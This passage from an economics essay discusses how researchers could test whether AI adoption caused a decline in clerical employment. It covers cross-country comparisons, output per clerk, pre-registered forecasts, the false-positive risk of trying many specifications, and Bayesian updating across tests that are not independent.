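Data from other countries help to rule out the business cycle as the cause. An American recession cannot easily explain a fall in clerical jobs in a country whose economy is growing, particularly if the fall there is also larger at employers that use AI more. But countries share many shocks, such as the pandemic and the rise in interest rates in 2022. A handful of countries can also dominate a result, as Bertamini and colleagues found. Comparing industries or employers within each country is safer than comparing national averages.

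Payroll records, job advertisements and unemployment claims come from different sources and should show the same change, but their agreement counts for less if researchers use the same exposure scores to sort the occupations in all three. Data on the amount of work done would help more. If insurers employ 6 percent fewer clerks and process 2 percent more insurance claims, each clerk handles about 8.5 percent more claims (102 ÷ 94). If claims also fall by 6 percent, there is simply less work to do. Sending work abroad would also raise claims per American clerk, much as imports made American factories look more productive than they were, so economists would also need figures on foreign contractors.

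Finally, economists should publish their predictions before the data arrive. In 2026, an economist could forecast that by the end of 2028 data-entry and claims jobs will fall by at least 10 percent at firms that use AI heavily, that the number of hotel receptionists will not change, and that the lost jobs will not return when hiring recovers. Without such a forecast, a researcher can try different exposure scores, age groups and starting dates until one combination shows an effect. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

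No single test would settle whether AI caused the extra fall, but several together can change a judgement a good deal. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI caused it, and that the clerical figures would pass each test 80 percent of the time if AI were responsible and 30 percent of the time if not. One pass raises the estimate to 53 percent, two to 75 percent and three to 89 percent. This assumes that the tests are independent. If the evidence on timing and the evidence on heavier use come from the same payroll records, an error in those records could produce both passes, so the second should raise the estimate by much less.
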